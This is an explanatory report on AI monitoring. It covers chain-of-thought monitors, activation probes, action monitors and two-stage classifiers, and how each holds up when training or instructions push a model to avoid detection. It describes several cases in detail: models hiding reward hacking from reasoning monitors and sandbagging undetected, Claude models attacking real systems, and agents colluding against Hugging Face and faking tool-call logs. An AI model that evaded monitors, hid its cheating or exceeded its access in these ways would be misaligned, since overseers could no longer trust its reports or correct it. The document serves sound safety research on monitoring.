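The method needs neither labels nor a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to get a low score from a monitor. The researchers had made the reasoning of three test models less revealing, by such means as compressing it or training against a monitor, and the method improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without these changes. The method might get a model like Astra to fill in some of its short or empty chains of thought, but the model could still do half an hour's work without them.

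## Which readings survive pressure to avoid detection

Training can make a model's reasoning more or less revealing. A reading point stays reliable under pressure to avoid detection, whether from training or from an instruction, only if its reading can't change much while the model's behavior stays the same.

If false alarms are rare, the share of runs that a monitor flags is roughly

share flagged = share of runs with misbehaviour × recall

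Suppose a model cheats in 40% of its runs and the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, so it flags 36% of all runs. After training, the monitor flags only 9%. The flag rate alone doesn't show whether the model now cheats in 10% of its runs and the monitor works as well as before, or the model still cheats in 40% and the monitor catches only 22.5% of the cheating.

### Penalties on the written reasoning

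Many different texts can lead to the same answer, so written reasoning can change a lot without changing the answer. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that this is a problem in practice. They found that a monitor could catch reward hacking by reading the reasoning, then used the monitor's score as a penalty in training. The penalty could suppress the visible evidence faster than it suppressed the hacking, according to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026).

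Zhou and Tao also cite later work by Max Kaufmann and colleagues, which found that the danger depends on whether two rewards conflict. If cheating still earns the task reward while a second reward penalises any discussion of it, training can preserve the cheating and remove the discussion. A reasoning reward that doesn't conflict with the task reward may be much safer.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, the share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent,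 while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the penalty would have done very little to reduce even the hacks that the model discussed openly. A monitor that relied on such mentions could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

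The vocabulary declined much more than the share of hacks that the model mentioned. The model probably wrote less about each hack, so a monitor that searched for particular words would have lost more of its effectiveness than one that could understand a passing remark. Google also did a comparable run in which the reward no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

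Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error gave the reward access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

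Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks Anthropic could have found the larger error by inspecting the reward's inputs in 100 random samples. With 8% of samples affected, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The chance of finding the smaller error this way is at most 1%, so it needs an automated test. One such test could alter only the reasoning in a random run and check whether the reward changes. This would show whether direct pressure exists, but not how it has affected the model.

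### Pressure that nobody applied to the text

A Redwood Research author doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and guesses that the models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. If so, training that rewards good-looking answers would also shape the reasoning. This is speculation about one company's models, but Zhou and Tao cite a 2026 study that supports the general idea. In it, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that training that judged only the outputs could still make the reasoning less revealing, and that the effect carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

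Developers therefore can't keep written reasoning monitorable just by leaving it out of the reward. They would have to measure monitorability before and after training, even when nothing in the training refers to the reasoning.

Some of the evidence in the text should still survive. Redwood Research expects training pressure to mainly affect how readily a model writes out thoughts it could keep to itself, and to have much less effect on reasoning it needs to write down. GPT-6 Astra's results under instruction fit this expectation. Astra often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, but it couldn't hide thousands of tokens of necessary mathematics from a full-context monitor.

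### Probes after a text monitor has failed

Developers usually leave written reasoning out of the reward, so it can show an intent to misbehave that doesn't appear in the model's answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that the same is true of activations. If developers start to penalise the reasoning, the activations are still outside the reward and may contain evidence that no longer appears in the text.

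*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on open models. The researchers trained the models on a reward that combined doing a task with satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. The tasks were either basic programming problems, which a model could solve honestly, or tasks where it could earn the reward only by cheating.

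The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while they continued to cheat, which reproduced OpenAI's result outside the company. Linear probes on the residual stream at those same reasoning tokens still detected the cheating with high recall after the text monitor had stopped working.

The researchers did not train the models against these probes, however. The text monitor was part of the reward, so training favoured any change that lowered its score, but nothing in the reward favoured a lower probe score. The study is good evidence that a reading left out of the reward can keep working when one included in it fails. It is much weaker evidence for the researchers' broader view that activations are a more robust place to monitor than text, because a fair test would put equal pressure on both.

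The study also found that cheating made the activations during the reasoning diverge from those during the answer, so a probe trained on one part may not work on the other. Duan's tests showed that ordinary fine-tuning can also make a probe stale.

### When training against a detector produces honesty

Probes can also lose recall when developers train a model against them, and sometimes probes that weren't used in the training lose recall too. But training with a deception probe can instead produce an honest model, and *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) maps the conditions under which this happens.

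In simplified form, this kind of training maximises

task reward − *α* × monitor score − *β* × distance from the starting model

The number *α* sets how heavily the monitor's score counts. The distance measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from their starting values, so a large *β* keeps the model close to its original state. Developers call this regularisation, and the usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

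distance = average of ln(new probability / original probability)

The average is over tokens that the new model writes, and it is 0 if training has changed none of the probabilities.

Zhou and Tao describe the outcome as depending on the combination of detector strength, regularisation and penalty size. With weak regularisation, reward hacking and evasion of the probe were common. With enough regularisation and a large enough penalty, the models became honest. A plausible explanation is that regularisation keeps the activations similar to those in the probe's training data, so the probe's score keeps its meaning, and the large penalty then makes honesty earn more reward than the alternatives.

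*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found a similar dependence in training with a lie detector. The researchers compared GRPO, which rewards answers that the model samples during training, with DPO, which learns from pairs of already ranked answers. Models trained with GRPO needed strong regularisation to keep them from deceiving. When the detector caught about 90% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, models trained with DPO deceived in less than 10% of cases, even with extremely weak regularisation. The researchers attribute the difference to exploration, since DPO gives a model little chance to discover new behaviour.

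The detector's recall, the share of lies it catches, also mattered. Training led to honesty once recall exceeded about 60% with one kind of reward model and about 75% with another. There should be a threshold because training favours lying when lying earns more on average than honesty. Suppose an undetected lie earns 2 points, an honest answer 1 and a detected lie 0. With recall *r*, lying earns 2 × (1 − *r*) points on average, which is more than an honest answer earns if *r* is below 50%.

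This calculation assumes that recall stays the same throughout training. If the model can reach a state in which the detector catches fewer of its lies, 90% recall at the start does not guarantee 90% recall later. Regularisation may help because it makes such states harder to reach, but it also limits what else the model can learn.

### Control over activations without training

A model might also be able to change its activations on request, as GPT-6 Astra can change its reasoning. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. The researchers told the models either to think about a harmless concept, such as bread, or not to think about it, while copying out neutral sentences. Monitors read the residual stream as the model wrote each sentence, without access to the instruction.

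The researchers set thresholds so that linear probes flagged 1% of the runs without any instruction. In most of the nine models in this part of the study, the probes then caught nearly every case in which the model was told to think about the concept. They caught only 5% to 21% of the cases in which it was told not to. The J-lens did no better, finding the concept in fewer than 10% of these cases in 11 of 13 models. A tool that describes activations in sentences mentioned the concept in 32% of cases when Gemma 3 27B was thinking about it, and in none of 500 cases when the model was told not to.

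Kowalski and colleagues conclude that models can hide from activation monitors, but most of the data are explained equally well if the models stopped thinking about the monitored concept. Most models lowered the signal only to about the level it had when nobody had mentioned the concept. A model doesn't need to think about bread to copy a sentence about a bus, so if it stopped thinking about bread, a reading that showed no bread was accurate. It would be dangerous if a model could lower the reading while still using the concept, but this task can't show whether any model can do that.

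The researchers combined six aspects of control into a score from 0 to 1, and the models ranged from about 0.06 to 0.54. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, scored highest, and newer models in most families scored lower than their predecessors. So there is no sign yet of the sharp increase with newer models that OpenAI saw in control over written reasoning. However, the score rose during the training of two Olmo models, from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end, though nobody had trained them for it. Control was concentrated in the later half of the network, and no model could restrict it to a chosen layer. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that monitors could read layers where models have less control.

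*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the dangerous kind of evasion, because it kept the behaviour fixed. The researchers asked models to raise or lower a score computed from the models' activations, and told them the score after every turn. In the main test, each model's reply was the same sentence every time, so the model couldn't affect the score by choosing different words.

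Three of the ten models showed some control over the score. By the thirtieth turn, Qwen3.5 27B scored 1.8 points higher when it was trying to raise the score than when it was trying to lower it. The gap was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6 27B and 0.4 points for Gemma 4 31B. These gaps are tiny on a scale where 98% of ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100 points. For the other seven models, the gap was within 0.2 points of zero.

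When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma moved its score by 24 points. But another model could move Gemma's score about as much by writing the sentences for it, so most of Gemma's success evidently came from learning which sentences scored well. Without this comparison, Baldelli and colleagues would have mistaken the result for control over activations.

The next test used six monitors, for deception, immoral actions and similar concepts, instead of the general scores. Eight models had to repeat sentences that a monitor flagged, such as a false statement for a truthfulness monitor. Averaged over the monitors, no model lowered the scores as instructed, and Qwen3.5 27B could only raise them, by about a point. Letting the models reason before each sentence didn't give them lasting control either.

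This result makes the findings on suppressed concepts less alarming. A model can drop a concept it doesn't need, but these models couldn't lower a monitor's score for a false sentence while writing that sentence. But the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, and the deception monitor was the weakest of the six, so a more capable model or a subtler form of deception might give a different result.

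In the same experiment, the monitors' scores for an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the models received their real scores or random ones. This drift was far larger than any effect of the instructions. An operator who sets a threshold using short conversations could therefore miss misbehaviour late in a long one, even if the model cannot hide anything.

### A score of zero after training

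Zhou and Tao tested whether a monitor's final score is a good measure of success when the monitor is part of the training reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems, each with one test that the model could see and usually two that it couldn't. The model was rewarded for passing the visible test, so it could cheat by writing a program that passed this test without solving the problem. The hidden tests revealed when it had cheated.

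The training experiments used three monitors. One was a linear probe on the residual stream. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because cheating models tended to settle early. One checked five points in the reasoning and the other checked only one. On saved runs, the three monitors had AUROCs of 0.775, 0.751 and 0.732. A language model that read the reasoning and code scored 0.505, no better than guessing, so the researchers left it out.

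They trained the model three times with each monitor, changing only the random seed between those runs. The table gives the median monitor score at the end of training and the share of the model's answers that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

| Monitor in the reward | Median score at the end | Cheating in each training run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% (one run) |
| Linear probe | About 0 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
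| Settling on an answer, five points | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Settling on an answer, one point | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

All six runs with the settling monitors ended with a median score of zero, although the model cheated at least 88% of the time in three of them and at most 16% in the other three. Average scores didn't reliably show which runs had more cheating either. With the one-point monitor, the run with the most cheating averaged 0.02, while the two with the least averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

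In terms of probability, a reading changes the odds of good behaviour by the ratio

P(low score | little cheating) / P(low score | much cheating)

All six runs, across both groups, had the low score, so the ratio is 1 and the score is not evidence either way. It would have been informative if the runs that cheated more had scored higher.

The penalty is part of the explanation, because it depended on how an answer's score compared with those of the model's other answers to the same problem, not on the absolute score. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this made a score near zero easy to reach. They also used very weak regularisation, and evasion was common under that condition in the earlier work on deception probes. The results therefore don't show how often a low score would be misleading in a better design, and three runs per monitor are too few to rank the monitors. But the runs do show that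 the same low score can accompany very different behaviour, even when only the random seed has changed.

The probe failed for another reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the model's code, but during training they read it after an extra question and answer that followed the code. At that position its score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, so the penalty had almost nothing to reduce. The probe failed because it was read in the wrong place, not because of pressure to avoid detection. A developer who looked only at the score would have mistaken this failure for a success.

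The hidden tests exposed both problems. In the three runs with little cheating, 70% to 79% of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs with a lot of cheating, so the runs with little cheating were not just failing more often. Zhou and Tao conclude that any monitor used in training needs an independent check on behaviour.

### Attention outputs, logits and actions

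Attention outputs remain almost untested under pressure. Kowalski and colleagues measured control only in the residual stream. Attention outputs may be less robust, because each is only one of many additions to that stream. If training moved a signal from one block to another, a probe on the first block would lose it, while a probe on the residual stream might still find it in the sum. But a signal that the model needs for its behaviour may have few other routes. Weng and colleagues found an important route from attention outputs to refusals in one model but not in another, so robustness could vary between models.

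There is little direct evidence for logits either. They are closely tied to behaviour, but if the software always picks the most likely token, a logit monitor's reading can vary widely while the text stays the same. A reply begins with "Sorry" whether that token has a probability of 51% or 99%. With random sampling, the reading can vary less without changing behaviour, because the probability of "Sure" determines how often the model writes it.

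Ordinary training also affects logits more directly than it affects the other readings, because developers train models to make some outputs more likely than others. The settling monitors are the closest thing to a test of this. Zhou and Tao computed the monitors' scores from answers they sampled partway through the reasoning, so the scores depended on the model's output probabilities. The scores fell to zero, but the cheating did not reliably decrease.

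A model's actions are its behaviour, so it can't change one without changing the other. But it may be able to cause the same harm in a way that the monitor doesn't recognise. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the reward hacking that developers notice might push a model towards kinds they miss. When told to avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra couldn't disguise an obvious attack from a full-context monitor, but it could sandbag without being caught.

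The hidden tests in Zhou and Tao's study remained so reliable because the reward didn't depend on them and because running a program shows whether it works. Even so, a program could pass them by handling enough special cases, without solving the general problem. Developers often have no hidden test for research advice or a security review.

The table brings the evidence together by reading point and kind of pressure.

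| Reading point | Kind of pressure | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Training on the score | Visible evidence can fall faster than cheating | Fairly strong, from closed and open models and one accident |
| Chain of thought | Side effects of other training | Reasoning can become less revealing, even on new tasks | Moderate |
| Chain of thought | Instruction | Most models had little control in early 2026, but GPT-6 Astra often evaded CoT-only monitors | Strong for Astra |
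| Residual stream | Training on a text monitor's score | Probes kept high recall | Limited to one study, without pressure on the probes |
| Residual stream | Training on the probe's score | Honesty or evasion, depending on the conditions | Moderate |
| Residual stream | Side effects of other training | Old probes often lost accuracy, but new ones recovered most of it | Moderate, from models of up to 7 billion parameters |
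| Residual stream | Instruction | Models suppressed harmless concepts but didn't lower safety monitors' scores | Moderate, from open models only |
| Attention outputs | Any | Unknown | Little tested |
| Logits | Any | Unknown, though a related score fell to zero while cheating continued | Little tested |
| Actions | Training on another monitor's score | Hidden tests still revealed cheating | Strong for code with good tests, weak elsewhere |
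| Actions, with the reasoning also visible | Instruction | Monitors caught obvious attacks but missed nearly all sandbagging | Strong for Astra, little known about other models |

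## How the reading point changes the safety conclusion

When a monitor finds nothing, the model may be behaving well, or the monitor may be unable to detect what the model is doing. How strongly a negative result supports the conclusion that the model is safe depends on the monitor's recall, which varies with the reading point.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's runs involve misbehaviour and that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 500 are then bad and 9,500 are harmless. A monitor with 90% recall misses 50 of the bad runs and correctly leaves 9,405 harmless ones alone. A run without an alarm therefore has a 50 in 9,455 chance of being bad, or about 0.5%. If recall is only 10%, the monitor misses 450 bad runs, and the chance is 450 in 9,855, or about 4.6%. In general,

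P(bad | no alarm) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

where *p* is the share of bad runs, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate.

When the weaker monitor raises no alarm, the risk of misbehaviour falls only from 5% to 4.6%, yet a developer could truthfully report "no misbehaviour detected" with either monitor. The weaker monitor's alarms are more informative. They raise the chance that a run is bad from 5% to 34%, compared with 83% for the stronger monitor, so a monitor with poor recall can be worth running for its alarms alone.

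An overall recall figure can also hide a type of misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Suppose half of the 500 bad runs are open attacks and half are sandbagging, and the monitor catches 98% of the attacks but none of the sandbagging. When the monitor raises no alarm, the chance of misbehaviour falls to 2.6%, but nearly all of that remaining risk is sandbagging, which is as likely as before. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra gave a similar result, with full-context monitors catching all of the model's attacks and almost none of its hidden sandbagging.

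### Three incidents under different monitors

In September 2026, Anthropic compared several monitors on real misbehaviour by its Claude models, which had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system and stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.

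The table shows what the monitors would have done with the transcripts. The offline monitor is a language model that reviews runs after they finish, the auto-mode classifier judges each proposed action, and the cyber classifiers look for misuse.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the reasoning | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Catches the incident |
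| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flags about 50% of actions | Not reported | Probably misses the incident |
| Auto-mode classifier | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions |
| Cyber classifiers | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns |

Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the offline monitor to classify the activity as allowed. The monitor did far better without the reasoning. With the internal model, the reasoning revealed the incident, because the actions looked much like an ordinary exercise. A full-context monitor can therefore do worse than an action-only monitor, even though it receives all the same evidence and more. A developer who ran the same monitor with and without the reasoning, and investigated alarms from either, would probably have caught both incidents.

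The high flag rates overstate how well the cyber classifiers detect misbehavior. Many of the flagged turns came before the models had reached the internet, when they were still doing the hacking exercise they had been given. A well-behaved model would have triggered these classifiers too, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests. If a monitor flags good and bad runs equally often, an alarm doesn't change the probability that a run is bad.

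Anthropic has since built a monitor for this kind of incident. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these transcripts, but it designed them after finding the first incidents, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test.

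The choice of evidence also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, the company relied mainly on the written reasoning and concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have used the models' writing to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

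The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident clearly made that judgment for only 1% of actions. The researchers also reran parts of the transcript with stronger evidence that the target was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more often that the target might be real, but its actions barely changed until a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

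Activations gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In 44 of the 234 actions where the text called the environment simulated, a tool that describes activations linked them to the environment being real. Such tools can invent things, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive by itself. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The reruns are the best support for that view, and they required access to the model.

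### How much a second monitor adds

If two monitors each have 70% recall and their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad runs. If they miss the same cases, they still miss 30% together, and the second monitor adds nothing. For anything in between,

share that both miss = *m*² + *c* · *m*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each monitor misses and *c* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%, so about half of the benefit of a fully independent second monitor has gone.

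The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 1% of harmless runs, acting on either alarm produces almost 20,000 false alarms per million harmless runs, up from 10,000 with one monitor. Requiring both alarms cuts this to 100 but lowers recall to 49%. When the operator acts on either alarm, the worst pair would miss the same bad runs and flag different harmless ones, doubling the false alarms without catching anything new. To keep the combined false-positive rate at 1%, the operator would have to lower each monitor's rate to about 0.5%. Adding a monitor is therefore worthwhile only if it catches more new bad runs than the stricter thresholds miss.

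Some pairs of reading points are likely to fail together because they share most of their evidence. An attention output goes straight into the residual stream, so if the model never computes a signal of danger, probes on both will miss the danger. Mishra and colleagues found that activations just before a reply and the logits for its first token both largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so both are likely to miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer. A CoT-only monitor and a full-context monitor can be misled by the same reasoning. It is better to pair either with an action-only monitor, except for detecting sandbagging, where the actions and the reasoning may both look innocent.

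A probe and a text classifier look like a more promising pair. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared their scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to get dangerous information from a model. The probe and a text classifier ranked these exchanges less similarly than two text classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and took less compute.

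The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to test it, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. Agreement between two monitors over all exchanges is only a rough guide to how often both miss the same attack. The probe was trained on another text classifier's scores, so it may have inherited some of that classifier's mistakes.

### A probe in front of a text classifier

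Running a strong text classifier on all traffic is expensive. In a two-stage system, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one:

total cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

Cunningham and colleagues studied this two-stage arrangement in 2025, with a text classifier as large as the protected model in the second stage. For illustration, they assumed that a probe uses 0.1% of the model's compute. If the probe sends 5% of harmless prompts to the classifier, the whole system uses 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% of the model's compute, about a twentieth of what running the classifier on every prompt would use. In their tests, the best first stages reduced compute more than tenfold without much loss of performance.

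Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because an alarm only leads to a closer look. But a harmful prompt that the first stage misses gets no second check, unless it is passed on for some other reason. If the probe sends 95% of harmful prompts to the classifier and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system's recall is 85.5%. The system sometimes did slightly better than the classifier alone, probably because the probe had removed harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. However, an attacker who gets past the probe also avoids the classifier, and the study didn't test attackers who adapt.

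*Constitutional Classifiers++* did test such systems with human red-teamers. The first version judged prompts and replies separately, and the next used a classifier that reads the whole exchange. A later version added a smaller text classifier that ran before that one, and the final version replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. In the table, a serious attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

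| System | Compute, relative to the oldest | Serious attacks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies read separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier first | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe saves compute because it takes almost none to run, whereas the small classifier in the third system had to read all the traffic and used about 77% of the compute. On a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The system refused 0.05% of all exchanges, so the second stage examined about 110 for every refusal. The final decision used a weighted average of both stages' scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

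The evidence that the probe made the system safer is much weaker. The last row's attack rate comes from one serious attack in about 198,000 attempts. At the third system's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 1.7 serious attacks in that many attempts, and would have had an almost even chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models. It is fair to conclude that the probe saved a lot of compute with no obvious loss of protection, but caused somewhat more refusals.

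These systems target misuse. Anthropic's offline monitor for misbehaviour also has two stages, but its first stage is a language model that reads the transcript. Once Mythos 5's reasoning had led that model not to raise an alarm, the second stage could do little to help, because it only filters the first stage's alarms.

### Keeping one monitor out of training

Two monitors can check each other only if one can fail without the other failing. If a developer trains a model on the scores from every reading point, low scores everywhere may be weak evidence that the model is behaving well. Zhou and Tao, for example, found near-zero scores alongside heavy cheating. The remedy is to keep at least one monitor out of training, so that the reward does not favour a low score there. A developer who penalises suspicious reasoning could hold out a probe, and one who trains against a probe could hold out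 a monitor that reads the reasoning.

How well this works depends on whether training a model against a monitor at one reading point also weakens monitoring at the other. Developers could measure this by training a small test model against one monitor and checking how much recall the others lose. The probes in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* held up encouragingly well in a similar test.

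The main objection is that a held-out monitor is useful only if someone acts on it, and acting on it also creates selection pressure. If the monitor raises an alarm, the developer may discard the model and train new ones until the monitor doesn't flag one.

However, this kind of selection undermines the monitor less than training on its score does. Suppose that 40% of candidate models misbehave, and that the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the others. If the developer takes the first candidate that passes, the chance that it misbehaves is about 6%. The monitor still flags 90% of new misbehaving candidates, because their training didn't teach them to evade it. Training on the score would instead change the model step by step in whatever direction lowers it.

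Selection still has drawbacks. Any misbehaving model that passes is one the monitor missed, so running the same monitor again after release provides little new evidence. Selection also helps much less if good candidates are rare. When 95% of candidates misbehave, the first to pass still has a 66% chance of misbehaving. Developers also adjust the training after each alarm rather than drawing candidates at random, and many rounds of this could favour methods that produce misbehaviour the monitor can't detect. One compromise is to use some monitors to choose between training methods and save the best monitor for a final check.

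Before it analysed the incidents, Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely or selecting models on it, so biased reasoning was, by accident, a held-out measure. The company then scored past and present models for it on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between 4 and 6, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Because the measure was held out, the drop is fairly good evidence of real improvement. Anthropic has now added tests of these behaviours to its pre-release checks, so good results from future models will be somewhat weaker evidence.

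Selection also fails when the tests can't distinguish between the candidates. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

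### The Hugging Face investigation

Outside investigators can use only the reading points that a developer gives them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

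OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, as well as over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't run the main model from the incident, because OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted it. They therefore had no activations or logits from it and couldn't test how it would have behaved in a slightly different situation.

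The written reasoning was very informative. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and wrote that they were joining it to learn how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could cheat. The record of actions was less reliable, because agents had faked some tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. They discussed this tampering openly in their reasoning, which they seemed to assume the scorer wouldn't read. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

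An action monitor reads a log rather than the behaviour itself, and here some agents had altered what went into the log. Their intent to do so was easy to see only in their reasoning.

Many of the transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read. METR left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive, similar to how Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded Anthropic's monitor. METR saw no specific sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that its staff would have noticed.

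METR's account of what the agents did and wrote is probably broadly accurate, since investigators could check the messages against the transcripts. But the investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training produced the behaviour, and transcripts alone are poor evidence on either question. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Removing parts of that data and retraining would help identify causes.

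OpenAI wrote in its report on the incident that its production safeguards would have detected the attack. According to Davies and Bearman, the company has also said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but METR's investigation didn't cover safeguards. A monitor that isn't running has a recall of zero, so the absence of an alert from it leaves a 5% risk at 5%.

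### What developers could disclose

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, point to the summer's incidents and argue that AI systems that people can't monitor undermine accountability. A developer's statement that its monitors found nothing is hard for outsiders to judge unless they know what the monitors read and how often they miss. Davies and Bearman considered 21 possible disclosures about written reasoning and recommend five:

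- Qualified outsiders get access to the original reasoning and to relevant details of the model's architecture.
- The developer publishes a score for how legible the reasoning is.
- It reports tests for each of the main ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, both before and after the later stages of training.
- It reports how much harmful behaviour evades its monitors, and any important differences between the monitors it tested and those it uses.
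- It compares monitors that read actions, reasoning or both, and includes a case in which the reasoning is biased.

In an audit of disclosures up to mid-October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each met the last recommendation in full and the other four in part. The companies are still hard to compare because they use different tests. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test open, partly to make the measures harder to game.

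Their list includes the share of harmful behaviour that evades monitors but not the false-positive rate, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect result. Without both numbers, nobody could work out how informative an alarm, or the absence of one, is. The list also omits probes and how often different monitors miss the same cases.

Davies and Bearman decided against measures of the training pressure on a model's reasoning, because outsiders often can't verify them and developers treat such details as commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable, but without this information, nobody outside the company can tell whether a monitor was held out of training or the model was trained to satisfy it.

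Davies and Bearman summarise other proposals that cover part of this gap. Shah and Dragan want more scrutiny of training practices that could make reasoning opaque, and would require developers to show that any move from written reasoning doesn't make models harder to monitor. Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research want outside verification of each model's opaque serial depth and a published policy on architectures that could reduce monitorability.

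Disclosure can give others a chance to respond, but it doesn't oblige a developer to change its plans. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors, drew a lot of criticism for it, and released the model anyway.
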